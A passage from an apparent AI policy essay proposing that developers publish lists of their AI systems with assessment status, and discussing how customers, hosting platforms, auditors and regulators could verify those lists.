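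None of this would stop a developer from giving a poor reason or running a weak test. An auditor could deter some of that by choosing a few entries at random and repeating the tests. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. Readers could do the same when a "not assessed" entry has no reason attached.

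### Who would check the list

Customers, journalists and researchers could check the entries for public systems against the developer's price list, product menus and download pages. This check needs no special access, and it could have shown that the report on GPT-5.4 Pro was missing.

Hosting platforms are best placed to check derivatives. Before accepting an upload, Hugging Face could ask which base model the uploader used and how they changed it, then compare the new weights with those of the named model. Chae and colleagues suggest platforms could also reward well-documented models with badges or better placement in search results. A mild reward seems wiser than a strict requirement, which would encourage people to invent answers or upload their models elsewhere.

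Outsiders can't check the entries for internal models or fine-tuning services, so that would take auditors, regulators or employees willing to report a false entry. The EU's AI Office should already receive some of the same information about the most powerful models, because companies that follow the Code of Practice must describe the versions on the market or in use.

### What a developer could adopt now

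A developer that already publishes system cards could produce the list for its public systems within weeks, because it knows which products it sells and which tests it has run. It could also publish its triggers for new tests and write the short record for any derivatives it makes itself. None of this requires an agreed assessment method or anyone's permission.

Reporting internal models may take longer because the company has to decide how much it can safely disclose, but it could start by giving each one a neutral label and a status. It could also pay for an AAL-1 audit. Reliable figures for the use of downloaded models, and audits that can find hidden systems, will take even longer.

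The first list would probably contain many entries marked "not assessed", so the company that published it could look worse than a competitor that published nothing. Several developers could reduce this problem by agreeing to publish their first lists on the same day. They accepted a common deadline in Seoul for their safety frameworks, which are much harder to write than a list.
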